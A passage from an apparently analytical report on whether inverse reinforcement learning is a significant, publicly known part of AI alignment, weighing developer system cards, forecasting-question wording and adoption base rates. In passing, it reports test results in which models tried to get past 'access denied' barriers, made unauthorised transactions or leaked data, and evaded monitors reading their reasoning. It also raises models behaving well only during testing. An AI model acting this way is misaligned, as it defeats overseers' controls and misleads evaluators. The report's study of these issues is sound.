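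Testing a step by removing it can also understate its importance. If two safety steps prevent the same failures, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would be disastrous. This is a reason to keep the naming test as an alternative.

### Why share of compute is a poor measure

Share of compute is an unreliable measure of a step's importance, because a step can be made to use less compute without becoming less important. This is true even though share of compute gives a single number and so looks more objective than either test. The Google Maps researchers compressed their model of the road network by splitting some road segments and merging others, which made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on route quality. If an IRL step took 8 per cent of a developer's compute, a similar improvement would reduce its share to about 3 per cent without changing what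 the step does.

Pre-training also uses far more data than most later training steps. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while PARED's 4,000 demonstrations contain about 2 million. By that measure, even steps that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant could look negligible.

It is also unclear which computation to count as IRL. Fitting PARED's reward takes very little, since it only requires estimating 44 weights and a constant for each audience. Most of the computation is in the RL, and a developer who used RLHF would do much of that anyway. For Google Maps, the published figure for training the final model is 1.4 GPU-years, or about 12,000 hours on one graphics processor. That figure doesn't measure how many routes the reward affects or how much it improves them.

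### Publicly known

Public evidence about a developer's methods varies in strength. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

1. A report or post in which the developer describes the step and names the product that uses it.
2. A research paper by the developer's staff that names the deployed model.
3. A press account based on named people or documents.
4. A leak, or a press account based on unnamed sources.

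The evidence for Google Maps is of the strongest kind. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), a post on Google's research site, reports that the learned reward improved users' routes in live experiments. It also explains that servers calculate and store a reward for every road segment in advance, and a fast search then finds the highest-scoring route for each request. The post is good evidence that Google Maps used the learned reward in September 2023, but not that it still does.

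A paper that does not name a deployed system is evidence only of research, even if the developer's own staff wrote it. Markus Wulfmeier, for example, contributed to the Google Maps project and was the lead author of the 2024 Google DeepMind paper on IRL for language models. His work on both shows that Google has people who could deploy IRL in a language model, but it does not show that Google has done so.

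Press accounts and leaks are particularly weak evidence here because, on the narrow reading, the difference between IRL and RLHF can depend solely on the data the developer used to fit a reward model. A journalist might accurately report that a company "trains a reward model on expert answers" without saying whether people compared those answers with others or the company simply assumed they were better. Such an account is a reason to ask the developer, but it should not settle the question unless the developer confirms the missing detail.

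### Why "publicly known" matters

*AI safety forecasting questions* contains two nearly identical questions that show the purpose of the qualifier "publicly known". The first is how many AI laboratories will have let the Alignment Research Center's evaluation project, an outside evaluator, examine one of their models before commercial release by January 2026. It is marked UF, for questions that may be impossible or too difficult to resolve. The second is how many laboratories "will publicly be known" to have done so, and it is marked FT, for questions that suit a forecasting tournament.

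Suppose that six laboratories allow an examination and four of them disclose it. If the question didn't specify "publicly known", the answer would be six, but people outside the laboratories and the evaluator could count only the four that were disclosed.

The same list marks a de facto agreement among leading US laboratories to avoid training runs above a certain size as UF, and a public agreement to do so as FT. It also marks a question about how many laboratories will try to monitor their large models for deceptive alignment as UF, with a note that laboratories might not make their safety precautions public. The same difficulty applies to IRL, because a finished product does not show what data went into its reward model.

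These marks are judgements. *AI safety forecasting questions* calls the boundary between them "fairly arbitrary", and it marks some questions about laboratories' internal practices as fit for a tournament without requiring public evidence. One such question is what proportion of leading laboratories will test for power-seeking behaviour before deploying models. The list often relies on a "resolution council", a panel that would make a subjective decision when the evidence is unclear. A panel could decide whether a vaguely described reward model counts as IRL, but it could only guess if the developer had described nothing.

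Counting only publicly known uses gives a lower limit on how much developers actually use a method. The count can rise because developers adopt the method or because they disclose existing uses, and it can stay at zero while private use grows.

### Hard cases

An ordinary RLHF reward model passes all three tests when a developer reports using it as a main stage in training a deployed assistant. This already makes IRL a significant, publicly known component of alignment on the broad reading, but not on the narrow one, because the reward model learns from comparisons. Much of the apparent disagreement about adoption disappears once people say which reading they mean.

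A reward model trained to score demonstrations above the language model's own samples is harder to recognise as IRL. Its code can be identical to an RLHF reward model's, with the expert's answer as the preferred response and the language model's as the rejected one, but nobody has judged the pair. If an expert and a language model each draft a student's email to a professor, the expert's draft automatically counts as the preferred one, even if the model's is better. The reward therefore comes from the demonstrations, and the method is IRL on both readings.

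Developers may also mix human comparisons with demonstration pairs. A reward model fitted to a million comparisons and a thousand demonstration pairs is still essentially an RLHF reward model. Under the narrow reading, a mixed system should count only if the demonstrations provide most of the evidence or the developer shows that removing them changes the model's behaviour. If the developer trains on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method does not count under the narrow reading because it produces no explicit reward.

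On-policy distillation comes closer to IRL than its name suggests. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) formulates one version as training on a reward that comes from the teacher. The student writes a response, and at each token the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens. Training reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, which is the average, over the student's own tokens, of log π_student − log π_teacher. Reducing it is the same as raising the average of

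r = log π_teacher − log π_student,

so each token earns a positive reward if the teacher finds it likelier than the student does.

In the running example, suppose the teacher gives answers A, B and C 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and the student starts by giving each a third of the time. The rewards are 0.74 for A, −0.51 for B and −1.20 for C. Adversarial IRL with a perfect discriminator would produce the same rewards from an expert with the teacher's answer probabilities, because its reward is f − ln π, where π is the student's probability of giving the answer, and its score f would equal ln π_teacher.

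The training signal is therefore the same, but adversarial IRL has to estimate f from demonstrations, while on-policy distillation gets it directly from the teacher. Distillation has no unknown to infer, so it is not IRL on either reading. DeepSeek's use of it still passes the tests for component, significance and public knowledge, so those tests cannot replace a definition of IRL.

One variant makes this ruling harder to defend. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts with a teacher trained by RL and a copy of it saved before that training. It rewards the student with the log ratio of the teacher's probabilities after RL to those before, which is the implicit reward that Beigi and colleagues estimated in their audit. The method thus recovers a reward from a policy, which is what IRL does in the general sense.

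The argument for excluding this variant is that its information came from the reward that trained the teacher, not from anyone's demonstrations. That reward might have been a set of tests that a developer wrote by hand, and the method passes it on to another model. By contrast, when Li and colleagues used a similar formula to extract a reward from an SFT model, the information came from the demonstrations used in SFT. Someone could still reasonably call the variant IRL with the teacher as the expert, so a precise question should specify whether it counts.

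Google Maps uses IRL explicitly and publicly, on a road network with 200 million states, but it is doubtful whether choosing a route counts as AI alignment. The relative gain in exact matches was 15.9 per cent for driving. The often-quoted upper figure of 24 per cent is for scooters and other two-wheelers, for which the researchers did not have worldwide data.

There is a reasonable case that Google Maps' use of IRL counts. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. The gate was almost never closed, so drivers kept using the road, and IRL learned to give it a large positive reward. The drivers' behaviour corrected a mistake in a hand-made objective, which is a small example of what alignment researchers hoped for.

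However, a route planner can only choose among roads, while most alignment research concerns systems with far more open-ended behaviour. If Maps counts, a shop's system for learning which products its customers like might count too. Route planning also benefits from IRL because every destination creates a new decision problem. A directly learned policy would need separate parameters for each destination, whereas a single reward for each road works for all of them. A language model is already a policy that handles new prompts, so its developer does not gain this advantage. Maps therefore shows that a company will deploy IRL when it solves a practical problem, but it should not settle a question about general-purpose models.

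A developer might also use IRL only for auditing, to infer what a model has learned to pursue before releasing it. This counts as a component because the definition includes checking. It is significant if the developer presents it as a main part of its safety testing, or if the findings lead to a change in the model. An audit that found a reward for needless refusals and guided a successful repair would pass the removal test, but an audit that a research team ran once and nobody acted on would fail it.

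Finally, a developer could train its main product with IRL and tell no one. IRL would then be a significant component but not a publicly known one, so the answer to the full question would be no. If the developer later disclosed it, the answer would change at disclosure, not when the developer first used IRL.

The table applies the tests to these cases. Each of the last two columns gives the overall verdict on one reading of IRL.

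| Case | Component of a system in use? | Significant? | Publicly known? | Counts on the broad reading? | Counts on the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF reward model that a developer reports as a main stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PARED, as published | No | Yes, on a research model | Yes | No | No |
| Reward fitted to demonstrations, if a developer reported it as a main stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
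| On-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reward read from a teacher's change under RL, as published | No | Not shown for a deployed system | Yes | No | No |
| Google Maps | Yes, of a route planner | Yes | Yes | Only if route planning is alignment | Only if route planning is alignment |
| IRL audit that a developer reports | Yes | If it is a main check or changes the model | Yes | If significant | If significant |
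| IRL used in secret | Yes | Possibly | No | No | No |

A question about future adoption should use the narrow reading, since ordinary RLHF already satisfies the broad one. It should also require a statement from the developer, because weaker sources are likely to omit the details that separate IRL from RLHF. The recommended wording is:

> By [date], at least one of [named developers] will have published a report, post or paper stating that it used an explicit reward function to train a publicly available general-purpose AI model, select its outputs or check it. The developer must have inferred that reward mainly from examples of behaviour, not from judgements of which response is better. The publication must either present this step as a main stage of the model's training or safety testing, or report that removing it measurably changed the model's helpfulness, honesty or safety. It need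 not use the term "inverse reinforcement learning". Hand-written rewards and scores taken from a teacher model's probabilities do not count.

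## What developers disclose about their alignment methods

Developers usually publish a system card with a new language model, which reports safety tests and outlines the training. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often publish a technical report as well. A developer that wanted to disclose using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a deployed model would probably do so in one of these documents. In recent accounts of their training, OpenAI and Anthropic mention reinforcement learning (RL), written principles and preference data, but not IRL, adversarial imitation or a reward fitted to demonstrations. These accounts are so brief that the omission is only weak evidence that the companies don't use these methods.

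The comparison below draws on OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V4. A single search for each of the Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 system cards found neither. The comparison does not cover Google's documents for Gemini 4 or the technical reports for Kimi K3, GLM-5, Qwen and Mistral Large 4, which may or may not mention IRL.

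The comparison does not cover newer models. TecAdmin's blog roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4. The comparison also omits the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through RL to think at length before they answer, which helps them follow its written policies. OpenAI teaches Astra its Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, through "a large and varied set of examples" of the principles in practice. It also trains Astra on particular difficulties, such as responding to signs of mental health problems and resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the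 model reads.

OpenAI does not explain what these examples contain. They might be demonstrations, with a good answer attached to each prompt, or situations in which Astra writes its own answer and a grader scores it against the Model Spec. Even if they are demonstrations, the method would be IRL on the narrow reading only if OpenAI fitted a separate reward to them, and it does not report doing so.

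The source of the reward is just as unclear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the improvements to Astra's alignment, and the system card adds that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Neither passage identifies the grader. It could be a program that detects when a model has altered a test file, or a language model that checks transcripts against a written policy. It could also be a reward model trained on people's verdicts on earlier transcripts, which would be IRL on the broad reading.

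The card uses the term "adversarial training", which a reader could confuse with adversarial imitation. OpenAI uses this training to protect Astra against prompt injection. An automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to plant malicious instructions, and Astra learns to ignore them while still completing its task. Unlike the discriminator in adversarial imitation, GPT-Red does not compare Astra with an expert, so this training is not IRL on either reading.

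Some of OpenAI's aims are similar to those of the IRL experiments, but it pursues them with written rules. PARED used separate sets of demonstrations to learn how to answer adults and children. OpenAI's safety policies instead set stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous activities, and OpenAI trains Astra to apply these limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18.

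OpenAI also trains Astra to get the user's approval before certain consequential actions, such as purchases. Astra follows a confirmation policy that specifies when it must ask, whereas a machine in an assistance game would ask because it was uncertain what the user wanted.

OpenAI tested its models with and without this policy in simulated workplaces. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak, 18.8 per cent of the time without the policy and 8.0 per cent with it. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, perhaps because its training had already taught it much of what the policy requires.

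Most published results do not isolate a single step in this way. In another test, when the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, Sol tried to get around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Astra's training included changes to the pre-training data, the grading and the defences against attack, so an outsider cannot tell which of these changes helped. Readers of the card can check whether OpenAI names a method as a main stage, but they usually cannot work out what removing it would do.

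### Anthropic's accounts of Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model that have the same weights but different safeguards. After pre-training, Anthropic trained the model to behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a set of written principles. The card describes this training in one sentence and does not name an algorithm.

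According to a separate passage, Anthropic's crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection presumably means comparing two or more responses and choosing the best. Adversarial testing normally means trying to provoke bad behaviour and, like OpenAI's adversarial training, does not involve imitating an expert.

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text data. Together with the passage on crowd workers, this is the clearest evidence in the documents compared that a leading developer still trains on preference comparisons.

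Anthropic does not specify how many of the preferences came from people, and a model compared the responses in its earlier method, Constitutional AI. It also does not say whether it fitted a reward model to the preferences, although that is the usual way to use them in RL.

*Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. The same description would be a little too strong for the documents on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, which identify kinds of evidence but do not explain how Anthropic turned that evidence into a reward.

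### The record by model

| Model | Date | Alignment methods named | Source of reward | IRL or adversarial imitation named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | RL, examples of the Model Spec, adversarial training against attacks | Written policies and penalties for cheating; grader not identified | Not in its accounts of training |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Post-training and fine-tuning towards a constitution | Written principles and workers' preferences; how they become a reward is not stated | Not in its account of training |
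| Claude Opus 5 | Summary dated August 2026 | RL | Preference data | Not in its description of text data |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Separate expert models, then on-policy distillation | Teacher models' probabilities in the distillation stage; other stages not checked | Not checked |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | 2026 | System cards not found | System cards not found | System cards not found |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
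| Gemini 4 | October and November 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5, Qwen and Mistral Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The rewards in DeepSeek-V4's distillation stage come straight from teacher models, so that stage is not IRL on either reading.

A developer could also use IRL to audit a finished model, but the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe mostly measure behaviour directly. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted signs of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic ran an automated audit of its model's behaviour, reviewed the model's training data and analysed its internal workings. Anthropic's card is more than 200 pages long, and none of its section headings names IRL, although a heading might not mention the method used.

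OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could and sometimes evades monitors that read it, at least when researchers instruct it to. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on that reasoning. An IRL audit might help meet this need because it infers a reward from a model's answers, but OpenAI does not propose one in that discussion. However, a model that deliberately behaves well during testing would give such an audit misleading evidence about its goals.

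### What safety plans take from people

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. To train an aligned model, they propose to improve people's ability to judge what an AI has done (amplified oversight), use those judgements to guide its behaviour (guiding model behaviour), and work out which situations the judgements must cover for the model to behave well elsewhere (robust training).

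This plan relies on judging behaviour, often with help from AI, and its outline of the three steps does not mention IRL. Shah and colleagues do not want to rely on human overseers alone, partly because they see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level and expect supervision to become harder as systems become more capable than their supervisors.

Demonstrations have a similar limit, which is tighter in some tasks because people can judge work they could not have produced. A supporter of IRL could answer that this objection applies mainly to copying demonstrations. If a machine learned what a mathematician values in a proof, RL could find better proofs than hers. But the learned reward would have to be accurate for proofs unlike any in the demonstrations.

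Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so their plan focuses on measures that fit easily into current training. They note that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. Assistance games seem to be one such approach, because applying them to language models would require a new kind of training environment. Fitting a reward to demonstrations would be easier to add, since developers already collect demonstrations and run RL.

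Two of the plan's authors had already worked on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), so unfamiliarity with it does not explain the plan's emphasis on oversight. Rohin Shah, the lead author, had tested whether a network could learn people's systematic errors along with their goals, and Anca Dragan had helped develop cooperative IRL.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards also describe the companies' frameworks for severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards on Astra even for use inside the company, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tests models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishes the findings. As the cards describe them, these frameworks determine what a developer must test and protect, but not how it trains the model.

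### Published research and deployed training

Google's staff continue to publish on IRL. The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues connects language-model alignment to IRL. Its co-authors include Markus Wulfmeier of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Google Maps project, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, who helped invent generative adversarial imitation learning.

The tutorial is evidence only of research interest. Zeng and colleagues wrote it to introduce alignment to signal processing engineers. They describe the standard alignment process as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They discuss fitting a reward to demonstrations as a method that developers could use, but they do not report that Google trained Gemini with it.

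Staff may publish on a method that their employer has tried and rejected, or that no product team has tried. A company may also use a method for years without letting its staff publish on it.

Press coverage seldom reveals which methods a company uses either. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) compares the model's benchmark scores and costs with those of its rivals and describes its gradual release. TecAdmin covers each new model's purpose, its price and how much text it can take in. This information cannot show whether a reward came from comparisons or demonstrations.

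### How much silence proves

Silence about IRL is evidence against its use only to the extent that a developer who used it would have mentioned it. Suppose an observer initially gives a 10 per cent chance that a certain developer uses a demonstration-based reward as a main stage of training. If such a developer would disclose this 90 per cent of the time, silence lowers the estimate to

0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1 per cent.

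If the developer would disclose it only 30 per cent of the time, silence lowers the estimate only slightly, to 7.2 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the answer depends heavily on how open the developer is about methods of this kind.

OpenAI's omission of human comparisons suggests that the lower figure is more realistic. Neither its safety overview for Astra nor the card's section on data and training mentions them or a reward model. The simpler explanation is that the descriptions are brief, although it is possible that OpenAI has abandoned RLHF, the method for which its assistants are best known.

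Changes in wording are equally hard to interpret. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI included in its description of the training data information that users and "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. The corresponding section of Astra's card mentions only "diverse datasets". Yet OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release, reports that OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create training data. People were therefore still involved, although that section of the card did not mention them.

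Developers' silence about IRL may deserve more weight as evidence against its use, because developers like to publicise new safety methods that work. OpenAI named GPT-Red and published its work on deliberative alignment, and Anthropic published Constitutional AI. A company that had made IRL work at scale might want the same credit. But it would also have a commercial reason to keep an effective training method from competitors, and its engineers might describe the work as "improved grading" without thinking of it as IRL.

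Outsiders cannot tell from the finished model either whether a developer used IRL, because SFT and IRL could in principle produce identical models from the same demonstrations. A researcher who has an open-weight model and its pre-trained version can calculate an implicit reward, but this does not show whether the developer fitted an explicit reward, or what data they fitted it to.

### What disclosure forms ask for

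OpenAI's public summary for Astra is a form completed for the European Union market. It covers the kinds and amounts of data, their sources, the use of web crawlers, data from users, AI-generated data, and measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated data for Astra. The form has no entry for how the developer trained the model on this data.

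On the form, OpenAI describes the professionals' contribution as data representing "real-world knowledge work", but does not disclose how it used the data. Suppose an accountant prepared a set of quarterly accounts. OpenAI could have used SFT to teach Astra to produce similar accounts. It could have turned her notes on what good accounts contain into a checklist for grading Astra's attempts. Or it could have trained a discriminator to tell her accounts from Astra's and used the score as a reward. All three methods would fit OpenAI's description, but only the third would count as IRL on the narrow reading.

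Developers describe their text data in general terms on the form, so what it reveals also depends on how each one chooses to answer. Anthropic's answer for Opus 5 mentions preference data used in RL, while OpenAI's answer for Astra lists broader categories, such as web content, source code and synthetic data. The forms are worth reading because one may mention demonstrations or preferences in passing, but an omission is little evidence that a developer didn't use them.

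Other legal documents concentrate on risk. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which addresses rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, documents how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. A company could describe those procedures in full without disclosing where the reward used in training comes from.

These documents show how two companies comply with the law, but not everything the law requires. We have not checked the EU and US legal texts, so we don't know whether any current rule requires developers to publish their training methods. We also have not checked the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose and could give a better estimate of how likely a developer is to reveal a method such as IRL.

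### Whether IRL is a publicly known component today

On the broad reading, inverse reinforcement learning is very probably a significant part of at least one deployed system. Anthropic's documents show that it used preference data in the RL that trained Claude Opus 5 and that people select preferences to improve its models. If Anthropic fitted a reward model to those selections, as is usual, this step is a publicly known part of the model's training. Its significance is less well documented, because Anthropic does not call it a main stage or report what happens without it. The standard process that Zeng and colleagues describe supports treating it as a main stage. OpenAI's documents for Astra are not enough to establish the same about OpenAI.

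On the narrow reading, the documents compared contain no evidence that IRL is a significant component. Neither OpenAI's accounts of training Astra nor Anthropic's accounts of training Claude report inferring an explicit reward from demonstrations. This supports the conclusion that neither developer has publicly shown that it uses IRL, but it is much weaker evidence that they do not use it, because their accounts do not rule out such a step.

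The question of whether any deployed model learned from a demonstration-based reward, as a main stage of its training, remains open until someone checks the documents for Gemini 4 and the leading open-weight models. Google's are the most important to check, because its staff have already deployed IRL in Maps and studied it for language models. A clear statement that a deployed Gemini model was trained this way would make the answer yes.

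## How to assess a forecast of adoption

A forecast that developers will adopt inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) predicts both how developers will train their models and what the person who settles the question will count as IRL. A single percentage doesn't separate the two, so two forecasters can give the same number for unrelated reasons.

No question on Manifold (a prediction market that runs mainly on play money) or Metaculus (a site that pools forecasters' probabilities) appears to name IRL, although web searches can miss a small one. A forecaster can instead use the wording recommended earlier, which requires a developer to report an explicit reward inferred mainly from examples of behaviour.

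*How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* argues that nearly all the effort in alignment-related markets goes into predicting when AI will reach some level of capability, which does little to help researchers choose what to work on. One reader suggested asking narrower questions about each research agenda, such as how useful it will prove to later work.

### Questions about other alignment methods

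The closest existing question is Manifold's *Will relaxed adversarial training be used in practice for LLM alignment*. Relaxed adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity instead of searching for prompts that make it misbehave. The question resolves yes if, before 2028, it is publicly known that such a technique can scale to models larger than GPT-3, usefully improves some aspect of safety, and is used by an AI company with a market capitalisation above $1 billion. In April 2026 the market probability was 79 per cent, with nine traders.

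That figure is a poor guide to IRL. The forecast question allows the technique to be a minor part of training or auditing, whereas the wording recommended for IRL requires a main stage or a measured effect. One commenter thought a yes was very likely because of a research paper, but a paper alone would not meet the requirement that a company use the method. The judge would also have to decide whether "market capitalisation" covers a private company's valuation.

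Other questions handle secrecy differently. Manifold's *Will Adam optimizer no longer be the default optimizer* is about whether the best open-source models of 2026 still use Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. If a model's developers have not published the details, the judge can ask them, and moves on to the next best model if they decline. This makes the question easier to settle, but the answer then covers only developers willing to disclose their methods. If the same rule were applied to IRL, the answer could be about open-weight models, and readers would learn little from it about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

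Manifold's *Will we get rational reinforcement learning before 2027?* is about models that reason about how to update their own weights. To allow for unreleased models, the question resolves yes if such a model is more than 50 per cent likely to exist, so the judge has to estimate that probability.

Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* gives examples of what would count as a yes and as a no. In this research, the Alignment Research Center tries to formalise arguments that are convincing without being strict proofs. A technique that works only in toy settings would not count, but it would be enough for a yes if Paul Christiano, who is closely associated with the research, publicly claimed substantial progress. A question about IRL should avoid such a condition, because a supporter's opinion is not evidence that a developer has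 used the method.

Loose wording in a forecast question can be a worse problem than a low bar. Accrue's *Markets by J*, which lists one Manifold user's questions, includes one asking whether people would learn by the end of 2024 that large AI laboratories use "something like activation addition" on their best models. Activation addition steers a model by adding numbers to its internal activity. If a question asked about "something like IRL", there would be a strong case for counting ordinary RLHF.

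### How the definition drives the number

Suppose a question asks whether IRL will be a significant part of AI alignment by a certain date, without defining IRL. A forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the judge will take the broad reading, which includes rewards inferred from comparisons, and a 70 per cent chance that the judge will take the narrow one. She gives yes a probability of 98 per cent on the broad reading and 5 per cent on the narrow reading. These values are illustrative. Her forecast is

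0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.294 + 0.035 = 0.329,

or about 33 per cent. Of those 33 points, 29 come from the possibility that the judge will count methods that developers already use. Fewer than 4 points come from the possibility that developers will start fitting rewards to demonstrations.

The table shows how the forecast responds to each assumption. The probability of yes on the broad reading stays at 98 per cent throughout.

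| Chance of the broad reading | Chance of yes on the narrow reading | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 32.9% |
| 30% | 10% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 51.5% |
| 4% | 30% | 32.7% |
| 0% | 5% | 5.0% |

Doubling the chance of real adoption from 5 to 10 per cent adds only 3.5 percentage points to the forecast, while raising the chance that the judge takes the broad reading from 30 to 50 per cent adds almost 19. A forecaster who is much more optimistic about the research but nearly sure that the judge will take the narrow reading also arrives at about 33 per cent. Averaging the two forecasts would suggest a consensus, even though one forecaster's chance of adoption is six times the other's.

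If the judge announces that only the narrow reading counts, the original forecast should drop from 33 to 5 per cent, even though nothing has changed in AI. This is a good reason to ask for the probability under each reading before discussing the evidence. Separate questions would also help. According to a comment on Manifold's *Will OpenAI give alignment researchers access to a model that is useful*, ten precise markets are probably better than one soft one. For IRL, one market could cover training, another choosing between responses, and a third auditing.

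### A threshold that depends on the judge

Even when a forecast clearly defines the method, its meaning can depend heavily on the word "significant", as in Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*. The question would resolve yes if such a breakthrough by OpenAI was publicly known before 2027. Its creator wanted advances roughly as important to alignment as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was to deep learning. Examples included finding the circuit that GPT-3 uses for addition and detecting deceptive alignment in a language model. The judge could also accept a breakthrough on an "I know it when I see it" basis.

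One trader commented on Manifold that the market's title alone would have justified a bet on yes, but that the comparison with the Transformer set a very high standard. The trader expected OpenAI to describe at least one advance, such as a better way to use human feedback, as extremely important, but did not expect it to be nearly as significant as the Transformer. When someone asked whether existing work such as Constitutional AI would have counted as a significant breakthrough, another commenter replied that none of it quite did. Others argued about whether explaining how GPT-3 adds numbers would be a breakthrough in alignment at all.

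Suppose a trader gave a 60 per cent chance to an advance that OpenAI would call extremely important and a 5 per cent chance to one comparable with the Transformer. If there was a 25 per cent chance that the judge would accept the lower bar, and would otherwise require the higher one, the right forecast would be about 19 per cent. Even a trader who knew the research thoroughly would have to guess how strict the judge would be.

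The market resolved no on 17 May 2024, the day news outlets reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. The rules also required a no if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised before announcing a breakthrough, and this clause probably decided the outcome. The result therefore does not show that the research fell short of the threshold. A market on IRL could mislead in the same way if its rules depended on one research group staying together.

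### A base rate from earlier methods

The recommended wording leaves the judge much less to decide, so a forecaster can concentrate on what developers will do. The forecaster can start with how often and how quickly developers have adopted earlier proposals. The table counts a proposal as adopted from the date a developer first publicly named it as part of training a major model. For proposals not yet adopted, the wait is measured up to October 2026.

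| Proposal | First paper | First named for a major model | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 55 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, May 2023 | 5 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | Llama 3, April 2024 | 11 months |
| RL with verifiable rewards | November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2 months |
| Cooperative IRL | June 2016 | None known | 124 months so far |
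| Debate | May 2018 | None known | 101 months so far |
| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | None known | 96 months so far |
| Recursive reward modelling | November 2018 | None known | 95 months so far |

Looking only at the successes makes adoption seem fast and almost certain, because three of the four took less than a year. Including the other four proposals corrects for this. In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the systems according to the verdict. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Recursive reward modelling, proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, uses models trained on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones.

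Debate is still an active research subject. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes it as a proposed way to supervise systems whose behaviour people cannot judge efficiently. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves larger-scale training and tasks without automatic checks to future work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges, while its effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy. *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises checking that the critic classifies answers better than the judge before using debate to label rewards on a new kind of task. This research suggests that debate is not yet a standard method, though it doesn't rule out private use.

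Counting amplification and recursive reward modelling as unadopted is more of an assumption, and a careful search of developers' reports could prove it wrong. It is also unclear what counts as adoption. In 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT, which points out errors in code, into the labelling process for RLHF. That resembles one step of recursive reward modelling, although OpenAI did not adopt the whole proposal.

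A forecaster can estimate a yearly adoption rate λ from the table by dividing the number of adoptions by the total years the proposals spent waiting. If λ stays constant, the chance of adoption within t years is 1 − exp(−λt). The four adopted proposals waited 73 months in total, or 6.1 years, which gives a rate of 0.66 a year and a three-year chance of 86 per cent. Including the other four proposals raises the total to 489 months, or 40.8 years, which lowers the rate to 0.098 a year and the three-year chance to 26 per cent.

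Most adoptions in these histories came early, so a constant rate does not fit them well. Researchers began publishing on IRL for language models in 2024, so a fairer comparison is with proposals that developers had not adopted after two years. Of the five such proposals (RLHF, cooperative IRL, debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling), only RLHF reached a major model by the end of its fifth year, which gives a base rate of 20 per cent over the three years from the end of year two to the end of year five.

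One success in five cases gives a starting estimate with very wide error bars. Even if the cases were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. They are not fully independent, since researchers at OpenAI proposed both debate and amplification in 2018 and Christiano was an author of both papers.

Small changes to the table also matter:

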